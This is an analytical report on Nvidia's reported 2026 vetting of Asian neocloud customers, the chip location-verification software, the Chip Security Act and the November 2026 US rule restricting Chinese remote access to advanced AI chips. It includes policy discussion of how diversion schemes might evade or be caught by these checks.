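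More telling red flags include an unknown installation address, a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power or cooling to run the servers, and an address shared with a company on a US sanctions list. BIS also recommended extra scrutiny of data centres with at least 10 megawatts for AI servers, which is enough for roughly 700 to 1,000 eight-chip servers, not counting the power needed for cooling. At these sites, BIS was more concerned that a Chinese company would use the servers remotely to train models for military purposes than that the servers would disappear.

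### Three invented buyers

Three imaginary customers show where the checks work. Each orders 100 servers with eight B300 chips, which cost $55 million at April 2026 prices.

**A shell company with no data centre** has a registered office in Singapore and plans to send all 100 servers to China. It fails the check when Nvidia's staff ask to see where the servers will go.

A shell company could pass the first visit by renting a data centre hall. At an assumed $300 per kilowatt a month, 1.4 megawatts would cost $420,000 a month, or about $1.3 million for three months. The gross margin on 100 smuggled servers was about $47 million in April, so a well-financed smuggler could easily afford to look like a neocloud for a while. To catch such a company, Nvidia would have to return at short notice after delivery and check whether the servers were running.

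**A real neocloud resells part of its stock.** This Malaysian company installs 80 servers and sells the other 20 to a broker who supplies China, where together they fetch about $9 million more than they cost. The company passes all of Nvidia's pre-sale checks because it has a working data centre and real tenants.

If a Malaysian-owned customer admitted that it sometimes sells servers, that would not be strong evidence of wrongdoing either. In July 2026 it could lawfully sell spare servers to another Malaysian-owned company, and BIS advised sellers to ask customers that resell for the next buyer's name. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists resale through non-Chinese companies among the gaps in the controls.

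Nvidia could discover that servers were missing only by checking after delivery, but it would not need to count them all. Suppose it had all 100 serial numbers, and an inspector picked 10 at random and asked to see those servers. The inspector would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 20 missing servers. If the neocloud chose which 10 to show, it could show only servers it still had, and the inspector would not discover the problem.

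In this case, a real, Singaporean-owned neocloud installs all 100 servers in Singapore and rents them to a Chinese AI developer in Shenzhen. The servers are at the location listed in the paperwork, the contract is genuine, and the tenant answers Nvidia's questions truthfully.

In July 2026 the arrangement probably broke no rule, as long as Nvidia did not know that the models would be used for weapons programmes or military intelligence.

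BIS had nevertheless made such customers a red flag. It told sellers to be wary of any cloud provider that could not confirm that its users were headquartered outside China. Nvidia would therefore have had to ask what the Shenzhen company planned to do with the chips. If the answer was harmless, the law left the decision to Nvidia.

If Nvidia rejected every neocloud with Chinese tenants, it would have turned away the most honest of these three buyers and approved the Malaysian one that was supplying smugglers. It would also have given neoclouds a reason to hide their tenants, such as by having the Shenzhen company's Singapore subsidiary sign the contract. If Nvidia accepted neoclouds with Chinese tenants, the white list did nothing to stop Chinese companies from using its best chips abroad.

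### Chinese-owned buyers in California

The white list reportedly covered customers in Asia, but on 25 November 2026 CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners. The two companies are RiCloud AI, a data centre company in San Jose, and Aivres, which exports AI servers. The US government has accused neither of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026).

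RiCloud AI's parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong, so the ownership was public. According to Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, Nvidia made RiCloud AI a partner in December 2025, about 10 weeks after RiCloud AI was incorporated, and counts its sales to the company as domestic. The licence rule for Chinese-owned buyers covers only sales abroad, so Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell the same chips to a Yuxing subsidiary in Malaysia but could supply one in San Jose without it.

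A site visit would probably have raised no concerns. RiCloud, apparently part of the same group, finished converting an empty office building in San Jose into a 10-megawatt data centre in 2021, according to the trade publication DCD.

RiCloud AI's contracts look odder. This year it agreed to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Agencia made a profit of $609,000 last year, so the lease is worth nearly 200 times its annual profit. BIS tells sellers to investigate this kind of mismatch, and interviewing Agencia would be the obvious way to do it, though the company may simply be using outside funding to enter a new business.

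Aivres is a harder case. It used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent, which the US government put on the Entity List in March 2023. Aivres itself is not on that list and belongs to the top tier of Nvidia's partner programme. According to a New York Times analysis of trade records cited by Faisal, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips.

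The recipients included Megaspeed and another company in Malaysia, Aolani, according to *CBS* (2026), a summary of the investigation by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Both provide cloud services to China's Alibaba and ByteDance. If they used the servers only for that, they resemble the hypothetical neocloud with the tenant in Shenzhen. But according to Asia Times, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that some servers built by Aivres had gone on from Southeast Asia to China.

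The Wall Street Journal also put Inspur's stake in Aivres at 33%. CBS describes Aivres as under Chinese control, and a one-third owner can control a company if the other shareholders hold small stakes or side with it. Because "ultimate parent" is undefined, even a seller that traced every share might not know how to classify Aivres.

After an earlier report on Aivres, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said Nvidia did not support diversion and sold only to well-known partners that worked with it to follow US export rules. Aivres fits that description, as a large server maker in the top tier of Nvidia's programme, but a company that became a partner 10 weeks after its incorporation fits it less well, unless Nvidia already knew the people or group behind it.

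The Aivres exports raise the question of whether Nvidia's reported white list covered sales by server makers, though most of them came before the list and so are not evidence that it failed. If Nvidia had told Aivres, Dell and Supermicro to supply only approved neoclouds, it could have cut off a firm like Aolani no matter who built the servers. A rejected neocloud could have ordered from a server maker instead if the list covered only Nvidia's own sales. Nvidia can evidently influence server makers' sales, since it reportedly told them in November to stop shipping to four Southeast Asian countries.

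When chips are sold through a server maker's reseller, the checking falls mainly to the server maker. Deutscher describes a reseller called Topmost, reportedly linked to a California businessman whom prosecutors have charged with smuggling chips to China. On its website, Topmost calls itself an authorised reseller for 2CRSi, a server maker and Nvidia partner. In October, 2CRSi disclosed a grand jury subpoena about a client that it said it had reported to the authorities. 2CRSi did not name the client in the remark Deutscher quotes.

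### What location checks would add

Software could repeat an inspector's one-time check every few minutes. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a monitoring tool that customers install on their own servers. It was designed to estimate where chips are from how long they take to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters report relayed by TechInformed.

The method works because signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 kilometres a millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between a computer in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen takes at least 26 milliseconds. If the chip is also in Singapore, the round trip can take one or two. A smuggler can't speed up a reply, so a quick one proves that the sender is close by. A slow reply doesn't prove that the sender is far away, because it may only be the result of a bad connection.

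The reply must also come from the right chip, because otherwise a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for a server in Shenzhen. Attestation, a cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine and its configuration unaltered, could prevent this if Nvidia built it into the location check. The computer in Singapore would then have to forward each message to the chip in Shenzhen, and the extra 26 milliseconds would show that the chip was farther away. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool offers attestation for Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It monitors Hopper chips such as the H200 without attestation.

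Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional tool. It made the tool generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). At the end of November, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. Once they have to run the tool, a chip's failure to report its location is a good reason to send an inspector. While the tool was optional, a missing report proved nothing, because many honest customers would not have installed it.

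Location checks would be most useful against the invented Malaysian neocloud, the buyer most likely to get through visits and interviews undetected. Its 20 missing servers would either stop reporting or respond from too far away. The neocloud with the tenant in Shenzhen would always pass because its chips are in Singapore.

Nvidia would also learn of a diversion only after the servers had left. It could then refuse the customer further chips, but those already in China might keep working. Nvidia has said the software is not a "kill switch", according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. In an earlier article on the software, Tom's Hardware wrote that it was unclear whether Nvidia could disable chips remotely.

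That possibility is behind one of the main objections to such technology. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor safety risks", over concerns that the chip could be tracked and turned off from abroad, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. Customers outside China might also worry about equipment that reports to an American company, and hackers could exploit a hidden means of control. Software that the customer installs and can inspect is easier to trust, but also easier for a dishonest customer to switch off.

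### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress want to make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It counts "periodic on-site audits" at the end user's premises as a mechanism, so the mechanism need not be built into the chip. The department would choose among several options and have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

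The department could therefore satisfy the act with inspections much like those Nvidia reportedly carried out in 2026, though for every covered chip sent abroad. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, fairly objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The Malaysian neocloud could borrow 20 servers for an audit it knew was coming, although an inspector who checked serial numbers would still notice.

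The toughest option would require each chip to signal its location when it came online. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's own representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But Nvidia's decision at the end of November to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that some form of location check is infeasible.

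In November, senators were considering the bill and two others on chip security for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). That group may include the Chip Security Act.

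Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and could not connect until someone had verified the licence. This might make smuggled chips useless instead of just revealing where they were. It would also give the US government much the same power over chips abroad that China's regulator said in 2025 it feared.

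## Who lost access to chips, and what did the cut change before November 2026?

No company appears to have said publicly that Nvidia removed it from the list, or that it reapplied or regained access. The evidence on what the cut changed between July and October 2026 is therefore indirect. Nvidia's sales grew as fast as before. Restricted chips seem to have stayed scarce and very expensive in China, but police and prosecutors were also active in those months, and no published figures separate the effect of their work from that of Nvidia's cut.

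### Why neoclouds were the most exposed

The Financial Times's sources said neoclouds in particular had failed the review. Many neoclouds are only a few years old, so they have little past business to show an inspector. Their ownership is often complicated because they need a lot of money early. A hundred B300 servers cost about $55 million in April, and a company with hardly any revenue has to raise that from funds, lenders and leasing firms, perhaps in several countries. If one of the funds has Chinese backers, even the founders may not know exactly who those backers are. A telecoms company that buys its servers out of profits has much less to explain.

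Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's best chips at home, so they are also likely customers for neoclouds in Southeast Asia. One of them may rent all the capacity in a small operator's data centre.

Nvidia's July review probably did not reject every neocloud that depended on Chinese tenants. In early November, Nvidia reportedly told cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen, and one reaction was that this would "definitely hurt business". The threshold would have had little purpose if the review had already removed every provider with mostly Chinese tenants, although Nvidia may also have been addressing customers outside Asia. Sellers reportedly began refusing to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese firms only later that month, after a new US rule, according to a CNBC report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly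 bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*.

Losing access hurts a small neocloud more than a large one. Charles Wong, head of Bifrost AI, told S&P Global (2025) that smaller providers compete by having the newest chips, and that large US companies can often work around a shortage when small firms cannot. He was discussing a possible US ban on Blackwell exports, but the point applies equally to a neocloud that Nvidia turns away.

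A neocloud that had leased a hall for 100 servers before it failed the review would still owe about $420,000 a month for the empty hall, at the rent assumed earlier of $300 per kilowatt a month. It would also lose the $1.75 million a month it had expected from renting out 800 chips at an assumed $3 an hour each. A start-up with interest to pay might not survive several months of reapplying.

A company that Nvidia rejected has good reason to keep quiet, because the news could frighten its lenders and tenants. Publicly traded companies generally have to disclose major events that affect their business. The rejected firms may therefore be mostly private, or the rejection may not have mattered much to the publicly traded ones.

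The main effect on customers that passed was probably delay. Business Today's *New rules of AI chip access*, an article on what the list might mean for India, predicted that few legitimate buyers would lose access but that sellers would ask more about where the hardware was going and what it would run.

Some approved neoclouds may have gained from the cut. Carmen Li, the founder of Silicon Data, told S&P Global that cloud prices in the region rose after China lost access to the H100, because demand concentrated on fewer chips. If that happened again in 2026, approved neoclouds could have charged more to tenants that rejected rivals had no servers for.

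### Singapore

Nvidia's customers use Singapore mainly to centralise their invoices. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, when it still sorted revenue by billing address, Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue to Singapore, but shipments there came to less than 2%. If a Singaporean company failed the review, the data centre left without chips might therefore be in Malaysia or Indonesia.

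Singapore is also a base for the foreign operations of several Chinese internet companies. According to Fortune (2025), US officials were reportedly investigating by March 2025 whether DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia chips through Singapore. DeepSeek has disclosed that it acquired Nvidia chips before the US controls took effect.

Singapore's government relies on its own fraud law in such cases, and doesn't appear to have commented on the July report. Its leaders spoke about AI chips in mid-November in response to the new US rule and the continuing investigations. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help the US check how companies used AI chips in Singapore. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that the two governments had also agreed to stay in contact about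 the investigations involving Megaspeed and Supermicro.

### Malaysia

Many of the region's servers are in Malaysia. The country had 117 approved data-centre projects in November 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). An approved project may not be open yet, and it may not contain AI chips.

Freifeld cited Malaysia as an example of a country where subsidiaries of Chinese AI firms might have been receiving Nvidia's best chips. So of the three countries, Malaysia is probably where Nvidia's review and the May guidance from BIS were most likely to affect the same companies.

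Malaysia had its own controls. Since July 2025, its trade ministry has required a permit to export high-performance US AI chips or ship them through the country, but officials can't use these permits to identify who bought the chips that stay in Malaysia. Fortune reported in March 2025 that Malaysia would track Nvidia chips more closely, yet on 1 December 2026 the minister responsible, Johari Abdul Ghani, was asking Washington for the importers' names. He said his officials lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

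The Malaysian government may therefore not have known in July which local firms Nvidia had rejected, or how many. It doesn't seem to have responded to the report at the time. In mid-November the trade ministry was still trying to find out whether companies had lawfully re-exported any chips they had imported, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026).

### Japan

Japan's inclusion is harder to explain. The Next Web described the three countries as the ones that came up most often in recent diversion cases, but that fits Singapore and Malaysia much better than Japan. As far as prosecutors have disclosed, none of the main criminal cases involves diversion through Japan.

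Legal rental may better explain why Nvidia included Japan. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent was getting access to Blackwell chips in Osaka through Datasection, a Japanese company that had moved from data analysis into renting out AI chips. Japan requires licenses to export strategic goods, but that requirement has little bearing on a server that stays in Osaka. If such deals were the reason, Nvidia's review was partly about lawful rentals to Chinese companies, not only smuggling. The Reuters summary gives no reason for including Japan.

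Nvidia was expanding in Japan at the same time. In its August results, Nvidia (2026) announced a partnership with the Japanese government and industrial leaders to launch what it called the world's first national AI infrastructure. A small neocloud in Tokyo could have lost access to Nvidia's chips in a quarter when Japan as a whole was getting more.

There does not seem to be an official Japanese response to the July report. The closest thing is a general recommendation from JETRO, Japan's government-backed trade promotion body. In August, its *ASEAN Policy and Economy Updates* (2026) advised Japanese companies in Southeast Asia to make their supply chains more transparent, with US monitoring in mind.

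### Supply and prices in China

The reported prices are too far apart in time, and too unclear, to measure the effect of the July cut. The last price before it, from June, was about $1.1 million for a B300 server. The next, from early November, was $2.8 million for a "rack" of unknown size.

Between those two dates, Singapore's prosecutors also brought more charges in the Aperia case in July, Taiwan indicted nine people in August, and the broker in the Supermicro case pleaded guilty in October. These cases would have made suppliers more cautious. The licensed H200s that reached ByteDance and Tencent over the summer should have eased the shortage slightly. By the time the November price appeared, neoclouds had also heard about the 51% threshold.

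Cutting the customer list should take longer to affect supply than arrests, which can frighten traders within days. A neocloud that Nvidia rejected in July kept the servers it already owned, and some it had ordered in the spring may still have been on their way. A dishonest neocloud might even have sold its servers into China once it could no longer expand, which would have increased supply for a while.

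Traders explaining the spring price rise had mentioned the Supermicro charges but not Nvidia's checks, so police action probably did more than the white list to keep smuggled chips scarce before November. The white list may have mattered more for chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, because police had no reason to interfere with a lawful rental contract, but Nvidia could refuse to sell more servers to the neocloud renting them out.

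China was short of American processors, and Chinese developers had complained about supply well before the review. In November 2025 Tencent told investors that its capital spending for the year would be lower than planned because of the supply of AI chips. Hostzealot wrote that the restrictions had already worsened the shortage, but a web-hosting company's blog is poor evidence of what caused it.

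No Chinese developer appears to have publicly blamed Nvidia's list for a shortage between July and October. Those that rented from neoclouds abroad had little to gain from drawing attention to the arrangement.

### Nvidia's results

Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 21%, from $89.0 billion to $107.6 billion, in the quarter to 25 October, the first to begin after the Financial Times report. It had grown 18% in the quarter to 26 July, which ended 13 days after the report. If the cut had seriously reduced Nvidia's sales, the effect should have shown in the October quarter.

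Some of that growth came from the H200s that Nvidia was licensed to sell to China. Those sales were less than $0.9 billion in the July quarter and $2.4 billion in the October quarter. Without them, data-centre revenue still grew by 18% to 19%. Total revenue was $115.8 billion, above the company's forecast of $105.8 billion to $110.1 billion, which Fortune (2026) reported in August.

A loss of the likely size might not show in these figures. Data-centre revenue rose by $18.6 billion in the October quarter. If the rejected customers had been buying 2% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, or about $2 billion a quarter, the rise would have been $20.6 billion without the cut, but nobody could tell that from the total.

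The revenue breakdown faintly suggests that smaller customers were falling behind. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, accounted for $60.1 billion of the October quarter's data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The other $47.5 billion, or 44%, came from AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. In August, Kress, then chief financial officer, had put the share from non-hyperscale customers at about half.

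If she meant exactly half, sales to those customers grew by only 7% in the October quarter, while sales to hyperscalers grew by 35%. If she rounded up from 45%, the growth rates were closer, at 19% and 23%. The category covers the whole world, including large American neoclouds, and was almost three times as big as a year earlier, so it doesn't reliably show what happened to perhaps a few dozen firms in Asia.

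Nvidia's August results announcement does not mention the customer list. The Asian news in it was the Japanese partnership and an expansion in South Korea with large companies including SK Telecom and Naver. Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the November earnings call, lists changes in Nvidia's leadership, pressure on its margins and the new US export rules among the worries at that time. Investors had not reacted much to the customer list in July either, since the 3.5% fall in Nvidia's shares that day was in line with other chip stocks.

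### Whether Chinese chipmakers gained

The Next Web argued in July that the cut would hand business to anyone who could supply comparable computing power without the same compliance burden, which "increasingly means Chinese domestic chipmakers". That argument is not very convincing for the neoclouds that Nvidia rejected, because their Chinese tenants would have much less reason to rent abroad if the neoclouds installed Huawei's Ascend chips instead.

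Buying from Huawei would also be risky for any neocloud that hoped to get back on Nvidia's list. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on US technology to make them.

Huawei could not have replaced Nvidia on a large scale either. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026. By its specifications, a 910C has roughly 80% of the computing power of an H100, so the whole year's production would equal about 480,000 H100s.

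Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the October quarter equals the price of roughly 1.5 million B300s, at about $70,000 each (the April price of a server divided by eight). That is nearly 4 million H100 equivalents, even if a B300 is counted as only equal to a B200. The estimate is rough because the revenue includes networking equipment and the server price includes other companies' parts. Still, it suggests that Huawei planned to make about an eighth as much computing power in a year as Nvidia sold in three months, and Chinese customers wanted most of that.

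Other suppliers were better placed to benefit. Wong told S&P Global in 2025 that customers were already looking for different vendors because of supply constraints. AMD, Nvidia's American rival, has to follow the same US export rules but not Nvidia's list. A rejected neocloud could also have bought older Nvidia chips second-hand, and its tenants could have moved to a neocloud that Nvidia had approved.

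Nvidia had little reason to fear that the chips it withheld would go unsold. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer, which suggests that it did not expect demand to fall short. In August it had forecast that sales would grow by 70% in its next financial year.

The argument is stronger inside China. A company that can no longer rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia may have to buy Chinese ones, and over several years that demand could pay for new factories. Tom Ramage of the Korea Economic Institute of America similarly told S&P Global that a Blackwell export ban could speed up the development of China's own industry. But when a chipmaker is already selling all it can make, extra demand at first raises its prices rather than the number of chips it sells, and four months is too short to build a factory.

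Beijing's rationing of the H200 probably helped Chinese chipmakers far more than Nvidia's review did. If the reported 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, Beijing was keeping out more computing power than Huawei had planned to produce in 2026.

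## How much of Nvidia's own vetting did the November 2026 US rule overtake?

Since 19 November 2026, Nvidia's approval has not been enough for a Singaporean neocloud to buy the company's best AI servers. The seller also needs a US export licence, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The same rule covers shipments to Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and data centres anywhere that give Chinese companies a lot of computing power.

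Under the November 2026 rule, the US government took over deciding who could buy chips in Singapore and Malaysia, which the white list had reportedly left to Nvidia. Nvidia's vetting still matters more in Japan and for finding out what happens to servers after delivery.

### The 51% condition

Nvidia had tightened its own terms about two weeks earlier. According to reports on 3 November, it told cloud providers signing new contracts that they had to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. Nvidia reportedly set this condition verbally, and neither confirmed nor denied it. A provider that lost its supply for failing to meet the condition might have no document to show a lawyer or a lender.

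If the reports are right, Nvidia had settled a question that was still open in July by deciding to accept a neocloud with Chinese tenants, as long as they were not most of its business. Serving Chinese tenants was generally lawful at the time.

Accounts of the condition differ on whether the 51% is a share of services, revenue or chips, and the difference can decide whether a provider passes. Suppose a neocloud rents 600 H100s to Japanese firms at $2 an hour each, and 400 B300s to Chinese firms at $5. Its non-Chinese customers use 60% of the chips but pay $1,200 of the $3,200 it earns each hour, or 37.5%. It would pass if the 51% is a share of chips but fail if it is a share of revenue.

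On any of these readings, Nvidia limited a share, not an amount. A neocloud with 10,000 B300s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, while one with 50 could rent them only 24. The condition would ensure that a provider had a real business outside China, but it only weakly limited how much computing power Chinese companies could get.

### What the rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the full rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, days after Huang's resignation. The rule took effect three days later. Following an executive order, it uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but it still concerns AI chips and servers.

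One of the two main licence requirements is based on destination and covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the shipments are properly reported, which must be done monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian-owned neocloud needs one for the same servers.

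The other requirement depends on who uses the data centre. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, wherever it is, will give Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. BIS looks at the ultimate parent company here too, so a Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. The requirement also applies to companies from Macau and the other places in the arms-embargo group. BIS will review licence applications case by case.

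This restricts the rental route, which had been the largest gap in the controls. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Wiley thinks BIS has narrowed that position without abandoning it. The new requirement applies to supplying the chips for a particular use, and a tenant who logs in from Beijing still does not receive an item under the export rules.

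The rule still applies if a neocloud signs a Chinese tenant after the chips arrive, because US export law treats a change of use within a country as a transfer, even if the hardware stays in the same rack. If a Singaporean neocloud buys servers for local tenants and a Shenzhen company later rents enough of them to exceed the threshold, the neocloud itself must get a licence. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers even companies that had no part in the original sale. It also applies to US chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

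Data centres that already had such customers before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like losing access to new chips than being fined. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, so these operators may have to apply before BIS has responded to any objections.

BIS also used the November rule to formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, whose uncertain status had led to the May 2026 guidance. It replaced the worldwide licence requirement with one based on destination, which covers far fewer countries. It also dropped the controls on the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

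### How many chips the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, the same as an H200. By Nvidia's specifications, a B300 in an eight-chip server performs about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, and multiplying 13,500 by the bit length of 4 gives about 54,000. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

| Chip | Calculation | Chips at the threshold | Eight-chip servers |
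|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 | 750 | about 94 |
| B300 | 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 | about 222 | about 28 |

An official figure supports the first row. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000. Dividing 12,000,000 by 21,000 gives 571, so the threshold must be more than 571 H200s.

Twenty-eight B300 servers would cost about $15 million at the April price of $550,000 each and draw roughly 280 to 390 kilowatts before cooling. In its 2025 guidance, BIS had recommended extra scrutiny only for data centres with at least 10 megawatts of power for AI servers.

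The invented neocloud with a tenant in Shenzhen has 100 B300 servers, or 800 chips. Together they have a TPP of 43.2 million, 3.6 times the threshold. Without a licence, it could rent the tenant no more than 27 servers. The 584 chips in the other 73 servers would have earned almost $1.3 million a month at the $3 per chip per hour assumed earlier, so the neocloud would need new tenants quickly.

Nvidia's 51% condition gives different results from the US threshold. The neocloud that rents 4,900 of its 10,000 B300s to Chinese companies would meet Nvidia's condition but exceed the US threshold 22 times over. A start-up that rents all of its 40 B300s to one Chinese company would fail Nvidia's condition despite being far below the US threshold. Since 19 November, Nvidia's condition has therefore mattered mainly for small providers and for any larger one that gets a licence.

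The law firms Wiley and Morrison Foerster describe the threshold as covering computing power for "an entity" and for "companies", respectively. A neocloud with two unrelated Chinese tenants on 15 B300 servers each would exceed the threshold only if BIS added the tenants together. The neocloud's safest course is to assume that BIS does.

A Chinese company might also try to stay below the threshold by spreading its work over several sites. To prevent this, BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which are networked to work as a unified whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. If a neocloud runs halls in Singapore and Malaysia as a single cluster, they count as one data centre. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

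Twenty independent neoclouds that each rented 27 servers to the same Chinese company might not count as linked. Together they would supply 4,320 B300s. The company would struggle to train one large model on chips spread across 20 providers, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. But it could use them to run finished models for its customers, since each request needs only a few chips. The threshold is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to training models than to running them.

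The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the next video in a social media app. BIS doesn't regard them as the same kind of threat. ByteDance might benefit a good deal, since its apps rely on such systems. However, a B300 used to rank videos can also train a language model, so a neocloud that relies on the exemption would need to know what its tenant is running, which the tenant may want to keep confidential.

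### What happened after 19 November

On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told server makers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to the Reuters summary in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). As in July, the Financial Times cited three unnamed people, and Nvidia did not immediately comment. It was unclear whether the halt would last only until Nvidia and its partners worked out how to comply with the new rule. As of 5 December, no news organisation appears to have reported that shipments had resumed.

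Much of the halt may simply have been compliance with the rule. Most buyers in the four countries now needed a licence, and few sellers could have obtained one within a week. For new deliveries, a neocloud that had passed Nvidia's review in July was then no better off than one that had failed.

Nvidia may also have stopped some shipments that were still legal. American companies could still receive chips in these countries, and Morrison Foerster notes a conditional 30-day grace period for goods already in transit. Nobody has reported whether Nvidia made exceptions in either case. A brief stop for everyone would be understandable, because the reporting procedure for American buyers was new and the Bureau of Industry and Security warns on its website that the instructions may change. The reported halt did not include Brazil, which the rule covers.

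Some sellers also went further than the rule. CNBC reported in November that they were refusing to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese firms, even though a data centre can give such firms up to 12,000,000 TPP without a licence. They had reason to be cautious. A server maker can't see how many chips a tenant is using, and a tenant that rents 20 servers today may want 40 next month. If the authorities later decided that the seller should have known a tenant was over the limit, it could be fined up to twice the value of the sale.

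Owners reportedly put some B300s up for resale, rental prices fell, and loans to the industry came more slowly. A neocloud that loses a large Chinese customer has to cut its price, find another customer or sell the hardware. Lenders also have reason to wait, because a rental contract with a Chinese company is poor security if the neocloud may have to end it in February.

The rule has made the servers harder to resell. A Malaysian-owned neocloud now needs a licence to sell spare B300s, even to another Malaysian-owned company, unless the buyer qualifies for the American exemption. With fewer possible buyers, resale prices in the region should fall. Rents inside China could rise if companies that had been renting abroad have to look for chips at home. But by 5 December the rule had been in force for only 16 days, too short a time to tell whether a fall in rents is lasting or reflects a few weeks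 of alarm.

China reportedly warned of countermeasures. An obvious one would have been to block Nvidia's chips, but Beijing was already withholding approval for most H200 imports.

### The July list and the November rule

The rule is public and the list is not, so any comparison has to set legal text against what unnamed sources told a newspaper.

| | White list, reported in July | US rule, in force since 19 November |
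|---|---|---|
| Countries | Asia, with stricter checks reported in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan | Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil; data centres anywhere if Chinese companies use them enough |
| Test | Site visits, contract checks and interviews; the standard for passing is unknown | Destination, the buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent, and the TPP supplied to Chinese companies |
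| Who decides | Nvidia, reportedly with the Commerce Department's backing | BIS |
| Which sellers | Nvidia, and possibly server makers | All sellers of the covered chips, including resellers and data centre operators abroad |
| After a refusal | The customer can reportedly reapply | The exporter can appeal |

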